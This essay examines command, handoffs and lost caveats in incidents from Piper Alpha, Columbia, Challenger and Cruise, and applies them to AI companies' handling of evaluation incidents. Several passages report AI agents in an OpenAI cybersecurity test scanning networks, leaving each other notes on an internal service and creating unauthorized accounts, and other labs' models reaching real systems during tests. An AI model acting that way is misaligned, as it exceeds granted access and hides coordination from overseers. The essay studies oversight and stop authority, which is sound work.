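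In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, found that the captain had left without giving clear operational instructions and that the copilots had not explicitly divided the tasks between them.

Part of the handoff followed procedure. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilot in the right seat said he had the controls, and his colleague acknowledged it. About a minute and a half later the pilot in the left seat, the more experienced of the two, announced that he was taking over. The pilot on the right took control back almost at once without saying anything. The two sidesticks on that type of aircraft don't move together, so neither man could feel what the other was doing. The captain returned around then, with less than three minutes left.

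The BEA listed several causes of the crash, including inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall, so unclear roles alone do not explain it. The BEA also thought that confusion and surprise had weakened the way the copilots shared their work. A clearer division of roles might have broken down under the same strain. Still, the copilots had to settle who was doing what when they understood the situation least.

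AI companies are building systems that could recreate this problem. OpenAI wants to be able to end evaluations automatically, and its new rules call for alerting both security and research staff to concerning behaviour. If the software halts a run and pages both teams, each may reasonably wait for the other, or both may start changing the same service. The company can prevent this by naming in its duty roster the team that takes command when the page arrives. The other team starts as an adviser and takes command only through an explicit transfer.

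### Orders from someone who has not taken command

Command can also become unclear when a senior person starts giving orders without a proper transfer of command. The trade publication FireRescue1 calls such a person a "command thief". Some take over abruptly. More often, it argues, they undermine the commander in smaller ways, by correcting them over the radio, challenging their strategy in front of subordinates, or sending instructions directly to crews.

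If a senior officer gives orders without formally taking command, crews have to guess whose orders count. If the incident goes badly, the nominal commander can say that someone else was giving the orders, and the senior officer can say that they never took command. Both statements may be true, which makes it hard to decide who was responsible. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, and here it arises with only two people.

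Under FEMA's guidance, the arrival of someone more qualified does not by itself change who is in command. The newcomer can take over under the agency's rules, leave the commander in place and monitor the response, or ask for a more qualified commander. An executive with authority over the agency can also direct a change of command. A senior person should not run the response while someone else appears to be running it.

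Orders may be harder to recognise in an AI company. An executive might join the incident channel and ask why nobody has turned the system off. This could be a real question, a suggestion or an order, and an engineer who reads it as an order may stop a service before the responders have saved the evidence. The incident lead should ask whether the executive is taking command. If not, the comment is advice and the lead remains free to reject it.

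Few people like asking a chief executive to clarify their role in front of the staff. Asking is easier if the company has already made the question a routine part of the procedure. Under this rule, an executive can still make a decision reserved for executives, such as whether to shut down a product used by millions of people, while the incident lead keeps command of everything else.

### Who may stop the system

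The authority to stop an action can belong to someone other than the person commanding the response. The *National Incident Management System* (2017), the US government's guidance for the Incident Command System, describes a safety officer who advises the commander but can also stop unsafe acts in an emergency on their own authority, without taking over the response.

Raftari (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI evaluations in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. His preprint compares the Hugging Face intrusion with incidents in which Anthropic's and Google's models reached real organizations' systems during tests. In his reading, several teams and outside parties each had part of the information and made decisions without a shared view of the incident. He would divide ownership among four roles, which the table applies to OpenAI's case.

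| Role | Main duty in the proposal | A question it would have had to answer at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Programme owner, named by the AI company | Accountability for the evaluation programme | Why run the evaluation with reduced safeguards? |
| Environment owner, named by the evaluator | Ownership of the test environment | Why could agents leave each other notes? |
| Security lead | Checking containment and holding stop authority | Should the run stop on June 27? |
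| Incident lead | Coordinating notification, evidence and repair | What must responders preserve before the July rebuild? |

A small team could give several of these roles to one person, as long as it spelled out the duties and the escalation path. Under this arrangement, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide on June 27 whether to stop the run, and the on-call staff would have known whom to advise.

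Raftari is less clear about who can order a stop than the four roles suggest. In one passage he gives that authority to the security lead, while elsewhere he calls for an on-call team that can halt all related runs and an incident commander who can pause runs across teams. All three could hold the authority, since an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than a missed one. But he doesn't say whether the programme owner could overrule the security lead, the dispute most likely to arise when a stop would delay important research.

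Restarting needs tighter control than stopping, since one person with poor information could override everyone else's caution. Raftari wants the company to test its correction before resuming, and he expects a record of the human decision. But he leaves the approval to "the responsible team" without saying which of the four owners must give it. OpenAI's decision to resume on July 7 would remain hard to trace to a person unless the company also recorded the approver's name.

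Giving the same person responsibility for containment checks and authority to stop a run creates another difficulty. A security lead who has certified that a test environment is secure may have to admit a mistake to stop the run. They may also see the problem as purely a security matter, as OpenAI's responders seem to have done in early July. Letting an alignment specialist stop the run independently would help with both problems but would cause more false alarms.

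The person given authority must also be able to use it. Raftari argues that naming someone on a form provides no real oversight if that person can't see what is happening, has no time to act or lacks a working stop control. He suggests comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the run. If the agent is faster, the system has to block the action before a person decides.

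Raftari acknowledges that nobody has validated his framework empirically. One of his hypotheses is that preset stop thresholds combined with centralized command will shorten the median time from detection to containment in matched exercises. Testing the two together would not show which one helped. A better experiment would have four groups of teams: one with only thresholds, one with only centralized command, one with both and one with neither. Researchers could also ask every participant afterwards who held stop authority at each point, and count how often the answers agreed.

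## How evidence and doubts are lost as they are passed on

An incident lead who has taken command properly can still make a bad decision because the briefing left something out. For example, the leaders of OpenAI's July 5 response did not know about the agents' message board.

Evidence is sometimes lost because nobody mentions it, and sometimes because people pass on only the conclusion they drew from it. March and Simon (1993) call this second kind of loss uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, a management classic first published in 1958. The first person to see ambiguous facts decides what they mean. The next person hears only that interpretation and can't tell how strongly the facts supported it.

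Suppose an operator spends half an hour on an alert about network scanning and finds that the scanning comes from machines running a security evaluation. The operator thinks the evaluation probably explains the scanning, but hasn't asked the people who designed the test. The operator writes to the incident lead, "Scanning traced to an evaluation," and the lead tells an executive that the alert has an explanation. Both summaries are honest and fair, but the executive doesn't know that the explanation is unconfirmed, or that one phone call might settle it.

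Some summarising is necessary because an executive can't read every log. But it moves part of the decision to the operator, who may not realise they are making it. The executive formally decides whether the run continues, but the operator's choice of words has nearly settled the matter. To judge either of them fairly, a reviewer needs both the evidence as the operator saw it and the message the operator sent.

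### How fast a caveat disappears

A caveat can be lost over several handoffs even when everyone is fairly careful. Suppose an operator's caveat ("we haven't asked the evaluation team") has to pass to the incident lead, the lead on the next shift, the head of security, and then the chief executive. If it has an independent 80% chance of surviving each of the four handoffs, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the chief executive. The 80% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates in AI incidents.

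Now suppose everyone also forwards the operator's original notes. Most recipients won't read them closely, so assume that a recipient whose summary lacks the caveat has a one-in-four chance of spotting it in the notes and putting it back. If the sender has the caveat with probability *p*, the recipient has it with probability 0.8*p* + 0.25 × (1 − 0.8*p*), or 0.25 + 0.6*p*.

| Number of handoffs | Caveat survives, summary only | Caveat survives, summary plus original notes |
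|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 63% |

The notes hardly help over a single handoff, but they help a great deal over a long chain. This is because a caveat dropped from a bare summary never comes back, whereas each new reader of the notes has another chance to find it. The percentages in the first column (without notes) therefore keep falling towards zero, while those in the second (with notes) level off at 62.5%.

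The weakest assumption here is that each handoff drops caveats independently, because people don't drop them at random. If everyone kept the same memorable 80%, that 80% would survive any number of handoffs. The lost 20% would probably consist of doubts that were technical, embarrassing or hard to fit into a sentence, and some of those matter most. People are also probably less likely to keep a caveat near the top of an organization, where briefings get shorter.

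### Piper Alpha

Explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on the night of July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) retells the findings of the public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for moving condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane. The crew had shut down pump A for maintenance. Workers had also removed its pressure relief valve for testing, and almost certainly fitted a metal plate over the open pipe. Each job had its own permit to work, the document that authorises maintenance. There wasn't time to refit the valve that day. *Background* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), a summary of the evidence to the inquiry, says the valve permit apparently came back to the control room during the shift handover.

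At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the night shift could not restart it. They knew that pump A was down for maintenance that had not begun, so restarting pump A was reasonable. A production supervisor signed off the permit for the pump. The inquiry concluded that condensate most likely leaked from the plate where the valve had been, and it exploded at about 22:00.

The night shift's belief about pump A was true but incomplete. The missing fact was in writing, but staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade instead of by location. The valve's usual position was also about eight metres above the pump and 15 metres away from it. Occidental, the company that ran the platform, had a procedure for maintenance and production staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But production staff were busy with their own handover at that time of day, so maintenance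 staff had got used to signing the permit and leaving it. The lead production operators did not review suspended permits together at shift changes.

This is the inquiry's best reconstruction, and parts of it are uncertain because most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The inquiry spent a long time on how much the night shift knew about the valve. In The Chemical Engineer, Cullen attributes their ignorance partly to a lack of communication at shift handover. An accident on the platform in September 1987 had already killed a rigger and exposed faults in both the permits and the handovers. The energy secretary told Parliament that the permit system had broken down in that accident too, and that Occidental had faced prosecution and a fine over it (Hansard, 1990).

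The original evidence therefore has to be kept where the next person will look. If OpenAI's internal team had written up the message board in a research channel in May, the security responders in July would have been in much the same position as the night shift, because the written warning would have been filed where people in a different field would look for it.

### Columbia

In the Columbia disaster, the document that decision-makers received contained the evidence. The space shuttle broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to assess the likely damage and presented their results on slides.

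The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints one of these slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide's title begins "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", which a hurried manager could easily take to mean that the real damage would be milder than predicted. The phrase actually referred to the choice of test models. The engineers mentioned only at the bottom, below several levels of bullet points, that the foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, while the test data covered pieces of 3 cubic inches. The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything the model had been calibrated on, though later analysis put the figure at 400. Tufte thought an honest title would have described the two models as irrelevant.

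The engineers had already shortened the briefing to fit the schedule when they gave it to the first group, and it still took 40 minutes. At the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, it became a three-minute item. Other engineers had explained in e-mails how worried they were, but those e-mails never reached the managers.

The managers also received no warning that the analysts were new to the job. Boeing, the contractor that ran the model, had recently moved this work from California to Houston. NASA had predicted a few months earlier that moving Boeing's functions would increase the risk to missions, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from their more experienced colleagues, and nobody asked those colleagues for help. The analysts' inexperience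 and their use of the model far outside its tested range were both reasons to put less trust in its prediction of limited damage.

NASA had lost track of doubts about foam over several years as well as over several days. Foam had struck the shuttle on an earlier flight, and managers cleared the next flight largely by restating previous assessments. After the strike on Columbia, the head of the Mission Management Team asked to see that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. By then people at NASA took it as known that foam was not a danger, and few had looked at why. This was harder to notice because the agency's problem database included only the foam strikes that staff had formally declared anomalies.

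The board makes a convincing case that information was lost as it was passed up to managers, but it is less clear whether a better slide would have saved anyone. Tufte wrote his critique after the accident, when he knew which line mattered. The board also found that the leader of the management meetings rushed towards a conclusion she already held. Managers turned down the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Those managers might have overlooked a clear warning too.

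Still, the slide qualifies the calculation above, because it shows that attaching evidence does little if the sender buries the doubt in it. The engineers circulated their slides as e-mail attachments, so anyone who opened the file could see the figure of 640. The sender has to put the main doubt in the first lines of the summary and attach the evidence so that readers can check it.

### Structured handoffs in hospitals

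Accident inquiries show how a handoff can fail, but they can't show how often a better one prevents harm. Hospitals have better numbers, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. The most studied method is I-PASS, whose name is a mnemonic for five elements that *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists:

- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
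- Situation awareness and contingency planning
- Synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor sums up what they have just heard

Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced the I-PASS handoff programme in nine paediatric residency programmes, which train junior doctors, and compared error rates before and after. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a later improvement study led by residents, reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, which are avoidable injuries from medical care, fell by 30%. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* puts the fall in errors slightly higher, at 26%, and gives starting rates of 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. On these figures, there were five or six fewer errors and about one fewer preventable adverse event per 100 admissions after the change.

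The study didn't randomly assign hospitals to use I-PASS, so other things may explain part of the improvement. Hospitals may have been getting safer anyway, or doctors may have taken more care because they knew researchers were counting their mistakes. A coincidence is less likely across nine programmes than in one, but a trend that affected all nine would produce the same result. The hospitals also adopted training and an electronic tool along with the five elements, so the study can't separate the effect of the elements from the effect of teaching people that handoffs matter.

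Later studies provide stronger evidence that I-PASS improves handoffs than that it protects patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs. Eight of the nine features targeted for improvement were still better after 18 months, but there was no statistically significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary tract infections. The better handoffs may have made no difference to patients, such complications may rarely depend on a handoff, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. An audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also used a before-and-after design and reported improvements in every element of the handoff.

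*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that most of its success came with doctors in training, and that it is less clear whether experienced physicians will keep using the method. That doubt may matter more for AI companies, because incident leads are experienced too. They also hand over incidents far less often than doctors hand over patients, so they get less practice. When they brief an executive, they face a gap in expertise that a resident briefing another resident does not.

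### Reading back, asking questions and overlapping

People can misunderstand a message even when it is complete. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked at how people guard against this in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They listed 21 strategies and checked earlier field observations to see which ones staff used.

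In all four settings the outgoing person briefed the incoming one face to face, and the incoming person asked questions. Observers counted 75 questions across 16 handoffs in mission control. With most of them, the incoming person was asking for more detail, raising a new topic or trying to confirm something. Eight were attempts to catch an error, with wording such as "Do you know that for sure?" Asking this directly counters uncertainty absorption, because the sender has to separate what they saw from what they concluded. Somebody new to a problem is well placed to ask it, because people with a fresh view were better at noticing that a team had fixed on the wrong explanation in research cited by Patterson and colleagues. A handoff can therefore also recover doubts that would otherwise be lost.

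In mission control, the two controllers also worked side by side for an hour, which let the outgoing controller watch the incoming one and correct any misunderstanding. Elsewhere, outgoing staff stayed on informally if the situation was unusual or the new person needed training.

Reading back, which means repeating information aloud so that the sender can check it, is standard advice, yet Patterson and colleagues did not see it during handoffs in any of the four settings. The observers may have missed it, since they had collected their notes for other purposes. The study also did not test whether any strategy worked, so it doesn't show that reading back is useless. I-PASS includes something similar in its last element, but nobody can say how much that element contributed.

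These checks catch different mistakes. Reading back catches a misheard server name, but an incoming lead can repeat a summary perfectly without discovering what the outgoing lead left out, which a question might reveal. Overlap catches misunderstandings that neither person notices until the incoming lead starts acting on them, for example by preparing to restart a service that the outgoing lead had deliberately kept offline. An AI company with responders in several time zones could schedule half an hour in which both leads are in the incident channel but only the incoming one gives instructions.

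### What to put in the message

The contents of a good handoff message for an AI incident follow fairly directly from these failures. The table lists six parts, each with an invented example of what OpenAI's responders might have written about the June 27 alert. The main events in the examples come from OpenAI's report.

| Part of the message | Imagined entry for June 27 | Why the next person needs it |
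|---|---|---|
| Observations | Network scanning from a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents are leaving each other notes on an internal service. | They can draw their own conclusions. |
| Inferences | The scanning is probably part of the test. | They can see that this is a judgement, and whose it is. |
| Rejected explanations | An outside intruder, because the activity starts on our own machines. | They can reopen the question if the reason turns out to be wrong. |
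| Open doubts | We haven't asked whether the test needs scanning, or who let agents use the service this way. | They know what to find out first. |
| Actions taken | None. The run is continuing. | They don't assume that someone has contained the problem. |
| What would change our minds | Any sign that agents have access nobody gave them. | They know when to stop relying on the first judgement. |

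Separating the first two rows matters most. The phrase "scanning traced to an evaluation" combines an observation about where the traffic came from with an inference that it was harmless. The inference looks much less certain on its own line. It should also carry the name of whoever made it and a note on their experience. NASA's managers didn't have that information when they heard the results from Crater.

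People are most likely to leave out the explanations they have rejected, because these seem settled. Passing them on saves the next person from repeating the work and also exposes weak reasoning. For example, ruling out an outside intruder on June 27 did not rule out a problem with the agents themselves.

The message should list the actions taken, even minor ones, and say "none" if there were none. On Piper Alpha, the crucial fact was that people who had since gone off shift had removed a valve.

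The last row resembles something Patterson and colleagues saw in every handoff they observed in mission control. Outgoing controllers explained their team's position on possible changes of plan as well as the current state of the shuttle. In one case a power unit had a hydraulic leak, and the outgoing controller thought the crew should turn the unit off for the return to Earth. With that explanation, the incoming controller could argue the case if someone reopened the decision. In an AI incident, such an entry lets a new lead recognise evidence against the old lead's judgement. A lead at OpenAI who read the last row in June and had someone look for unexplained access might have found the agents' unauthorized accounts about a week before responders did. That row is much easier to write in October than it was in June, so the entry should describe a general type of evidence rather than try to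 predict the exact event.

The message should link to the original logs and alerts, preserved unaltered, whether a person or a language model wrote the summary. If there is time, the incoming lead should glance at them before the briefing, as staff in several of the settings Patterson studied did with their logs and displays. Someone who hears the outgoing lead's theory first may interpret the evidence only in terms of that theory.

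### Whether forms do more harm than good

Experienced responders often dislike forms, with some reason. Forms take time to fill in during an emergency, and people learn to do it without thinking, so they can easily write "none" in a box marked "open doubts".

The accident inquiries offer some support for this. On Piper Alpha, people used permits as a substitute for the conversations the permits were supposed to prompt. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warns that condensing an analysis to fit a standard form loses information. It found that many of NASA's hazard reports relied on stock judgements that earlier flights had made a hazard an "Accepted Risk". NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than 36% of them had not been reviewed in ten years. Patterson and colleagues also saw no one cover topics in the same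 order each time. According to Infection Control Today's report on the study, staff preferred to choose topics by importance.

The worry about time seems the weaker half of the objection. Typical handoffs in Patterson's four settings took between one and 15 minutes, and the people doing them were responsible for trains, ambulances and reactors. At OpenAI on July 19, a five-minute handoff would have taken less than 2% of the time between the alert and the first stopped evaluations. A form can also save time. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance among trainees from 73% to 96%, halved communication errors and made the work more efficient. When minutes matter, the outgoing lead should contain the problem first and write the message afterwards. Staff in all four settings finished short, critical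 tasks before handing over.

Routine is harder to prevent, and the I-PASS studies suggest it is a real problem. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* names keeping up compliance as the method's most evident limitation. A very long form would probably make things worse. Robert Wears, a patient-safety researcher interviewed in Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs*, suggests a short sheet that covers only the high points and that both people can look at together. An incident lead could similarly open with the most important doubt, talk freely, and then use the six parts to check for anything missing.

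A company can also track how often messages list "none" under open doubts. If nine out of ten do, either its incidents are unusually simple or its staff have stopped thinking about that line. To find out which, a reviewer can take a few old handoffs, ask the senders what they had been unsure about, and check how much of it the receivers heard. During a handoff, the receiver can refuse to accept "none" until the sender has answered one question about how they know. This requires the sender to still be there. On Piper Alpha, a night-shift supervisor who asked "Is anything else missing from pump A?" would have needed someone from the day shift to answer.

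## When the decision reaches executives

Only executives can commit the whole organization to a course of action, but they usually hear about an incident last, after everyone below them has summarized it, and they tend to know the least about the system involved.

An executive can ratify a specialist's decision, override it, or make a new decision that nobody below had the authority to make. All three may end in the same signature, so a reviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

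| What the executive does | Example | What a reviewer needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifies | Agrees with the security lead that a service should stay offline | The recommendation, the doubts the executive saw, and evidence that they could have refused |
| Overrides | Orders the service back online | The original recommendation, unaltered, the reasons for rejecting it, and whether the specialist still objects |
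| Makes a new decision | Tells customers about the incident | The options considered, whom the executive consulted, and what those people knew |

Executives can legitimately override a specialist, because they have to weigh customers, money and the law as well as the specialist's concerns. But if the next person up mistakes the override for agreement with the specialist, they won't know there was anything to question.

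### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA about the cold weather forecast for the next morning's launch. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would harden and close too slowly. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the seals were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

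According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, then attacked the recommendation during a teleconference. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy argued that such a limit might delay the launch until April.

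Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. One of them, Joe Kilminster, read NASA a recommendation to launch and later faxed a signed copy.

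Boisjoly testified that he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing from engineers. Thiokol's managers could have used that right openly by telling NASA that their engineers advised against launching but management recommended it anyway. Instead, they replaced the engineers' recommendation with their own. Anyone who saw only the fax would have taken it for the company's agreed technical advice.

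The Marshall managers on the call knew that Thiokol had changed its position, but the people making the final launch decision did not. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter up a level. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the argument with Thiokol. He testified that his own level was responsible for the issue and had resolved it.

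At five the next morning Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed. He was outside the formal chain for launch decisions and told nobody in it. When the commission's chairman later asked four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, all four said they had not known about Thiokol's objections before the launch.

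"Resolved" was accurate in that Thiokol had signed a recommendation to launch, but it concealed that managers had overruled the engineers. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is probably right, although the decision-makers testified after seven people had died, when hardly anyone would have admitted that the warning would have made no difference. They should have heard about the dispute in any case, because they were deciding whether to accept the risk.

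Lund also described how the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening its managers were instead trying to prove that the seals would fail, and they couldn't. An executive who overrides a safety recommendation should therefore write down which side had to prove its case. Having to do so might have helped someone at Thiokol notice the shift.

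### More than a signature

Aldrich had the authority to delay the launch but lacked the information that would have given him a reason to. In Hill's theory of executive judgement, such an approval falls short of "authorisation with answerability", which requires an identifiable person with authority, reasons that others can inspect, an effective power to intervene, and a forum to answer to. A signature is not enough if the signer could not see the relevant uncertainty or had no real chance to change, limit or refuse the action.

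Hill uses "qualification attrition" to describe the loss of caveats, assumptions and dissent before a decision reaches its approver. The concept resembles March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, but Hill also compares what survives with what the approver's role requires. Hill calls the shortfall a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between what a sound decision must be based on and what the approver can find, understand and challenge.

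Hill distinguishes losing caveats from losing detail, since a one-page summary can keep every important doubt that a long report might bury. He suggests that an executive who can't get an adequate account may find a smaller or more reversible commitment easier to defend than more paperwork. In an AI incident, that might mean approving a restart for one evaluation and reviewing the decision the next day.

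Hill has not tested this theory. His central prediction is that a wider gap makes executives more likely to act on inadequate grounds, even if the analysis is equally good and everyone along the way relied on it appropriately. He accepts that the theory adds little if the gap is just another name for bad analysis or misplaced trust.

To separate these, researchers could put executives through a simulated incident and give them all conclusions from the same accurate analysis. Half would get a briefing that kept the caveats, and half would get one that had lost them through several rounds of summarising. The researchers could also vary whether the executives have a practical way to refuse, then judge each decision against the full evidence. If the two groups decided equally well, that would count against Hill. Testing the theory on real incidents would require successive drafts of a briefing,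 which companies rarely publish.

### What Cruise's leaders knew

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It had misclassified the crash as a side collision, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and causing serious injuries.

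Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors. The investigators did not interview any regulators, so their conclusions about motive deserve some caution, but the messages quoted in the report are good evidence of who knew what.

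A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. He was told to take his phone to a Cruise office instead of posting his pictures in the usual channel, and he did so, believing the instruction was meant to protect the woman's privacy. His photographs were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but it did not record who looked at which picture.

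Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who monitored the cars, may also have noticed. One told a colleague that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of this person and another operator only after Cruise had announced mass layoffs, and neither gave an interview. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

By the next morning the company's leaders did know.

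| Time, October 3 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, an engineering director, tells an incident channel with 77 members that the car apparently moved with the woman under it. |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging. |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and keep a public statement that leaves it out. |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, without mentioning it. |
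| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without mentioning it. |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers show senior leaders a detailed analysis of the car's movements. |
| 3:30 p.m. | City officials watch the full video, ask whether the car moved with the woman underneath, and hear that it did. |

Knowledge of the dragging spread unevenly, even among senior staff. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, sat with the DMV's director during the 11:30 briefing and said he left unaware of it. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, said she did not know about it when she briefed the mayor's office that morning, although records list her as attending the crisis meeting at six. An attendance list can't establish what someone took in. The same problem applies to later questions, such as whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was briefed on the Australian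 Medicare case.

Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video and answer whatever they asked. While preparing for the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". But Wood played the video from home over a poor internet connection, so NHTSA's officials did not see all of it clearly, and nobody told them what they had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but did not upload it for the DMV until October 13.

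Whether the DMV saw the full video on October 3 remains disputed, and a forensic search of Wood's computer couldn't settle it. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have told the regulators outright that its car had dragged someone. That seems right, since regulators who don't know about the dragging have no reason to ask about it.

The first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about it drafted the first report and sent it for approval to a group that included a lawyer who did. The revisions changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The paralegal filed the second report without review, which company rules allowed if he thought nothing had changed. Cruise included the dragging in the third report, on November 3, after GM pressed it to.

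Cruise's communications staff gave reporters a worse account, telling them well into the afternoon of October 3 that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even though senior members of the team already knew that it had not.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it at the October 3 meeting. The DMV wrote that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. On December 1 the state utilities commission ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle.

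Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned along with other senior executives, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In all, 11 employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the regulatory briefings left. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations.

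Those investigations were still open when Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. One employee did recall a participant in the DMV briefing saying afterwards that they were lucky the officials hadn't asked. But Cruise gave one regulator the full video and showed it to city officials on the same day, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide it from the DMV.

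### A decision nobody owned

Quinn Emanuel mainly faulted the company for having "no captain of the ship". More than 200 people passed through its virtual war room, but nobody took responsibility for making sure that every regulator heard the important facts. Hill's gap explains Bleich's position at the DMV briefing, but not Vogt's, since the senior leaders had discussed the dragging that morning. Even with better briefings, the company would have needed someone to take responsibility for deciding what to tell regulators and for checking afterwards that they had understood it.

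One decision can be traced to named executives. At the 12:40 meeting, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

Even here, a reviewer can't tell whether Vogt and West overrode the engineers' recommendation to ground the cars or made a new decision on a question the engineers had only asked. Like Thiokol, the two executives also reversed the burden of proof, because they wanted data to justify stopping rather than carrying on. Cruise's cars kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks, until the DMV stopped them, and the company then recalled its software over the same fault. That doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable,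 since a rare fault may not recur for a long time. But a written comparison of the likely harm from another such crash with the downsides of a pause would have let others judge it.

Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large technology companies. He attributes the disagreement to a clash between that industry's culture and that of safety-critical engineering. He may well be right about what is normal, but a regulator used to judging cars or aircraft is unlikely to accept common practice in software as an excuse from an AI company.

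### The advantages of not knowing

Market Business News reports that, in a survey commissioned by IBM, four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of the organizations where this happened, 40% reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives between September 14 and 24, 2026, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

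IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits if executives worry about this. It also counted incidents broadly, including data exposure and bad decisions by AI systems as well as security breaches. Executives reported the answers themselves, and nobody audited them. The problem with Challenger's seals reached Lucas too, so an incident reaching a board doesn't show that the board was well informed. The board may have seen only one reassuring line in a monthly summary.

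Some executives may prefer the reassuring line. Ignorance is one of the standard excuses that Thompson describes, so an executive who never asks has a better defence than one who asks and then does nothing. Suppose an executive suspects a problem, and confirming it would require them to accept a loss *C*, for example from a shutdown. Let *L* be the penalty for knowing about the problem and ignoring it, *q* the chance that harm follows and comes to light, and *s* the share of the penalty that an executive who didn't know would still face. A purely selfish executive will avoid asking whenever *q* × *s* × *L* is less than *C*.

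If *L* is ten times *C* and *q* is 20%, an executive who can't plead ignorance expects to lose twice *C* by not asking, so asking is the better choice. If ignorance removes three-quarters of the penalty, the expected loss falls to half of *C*, and the executive does better by not asking.

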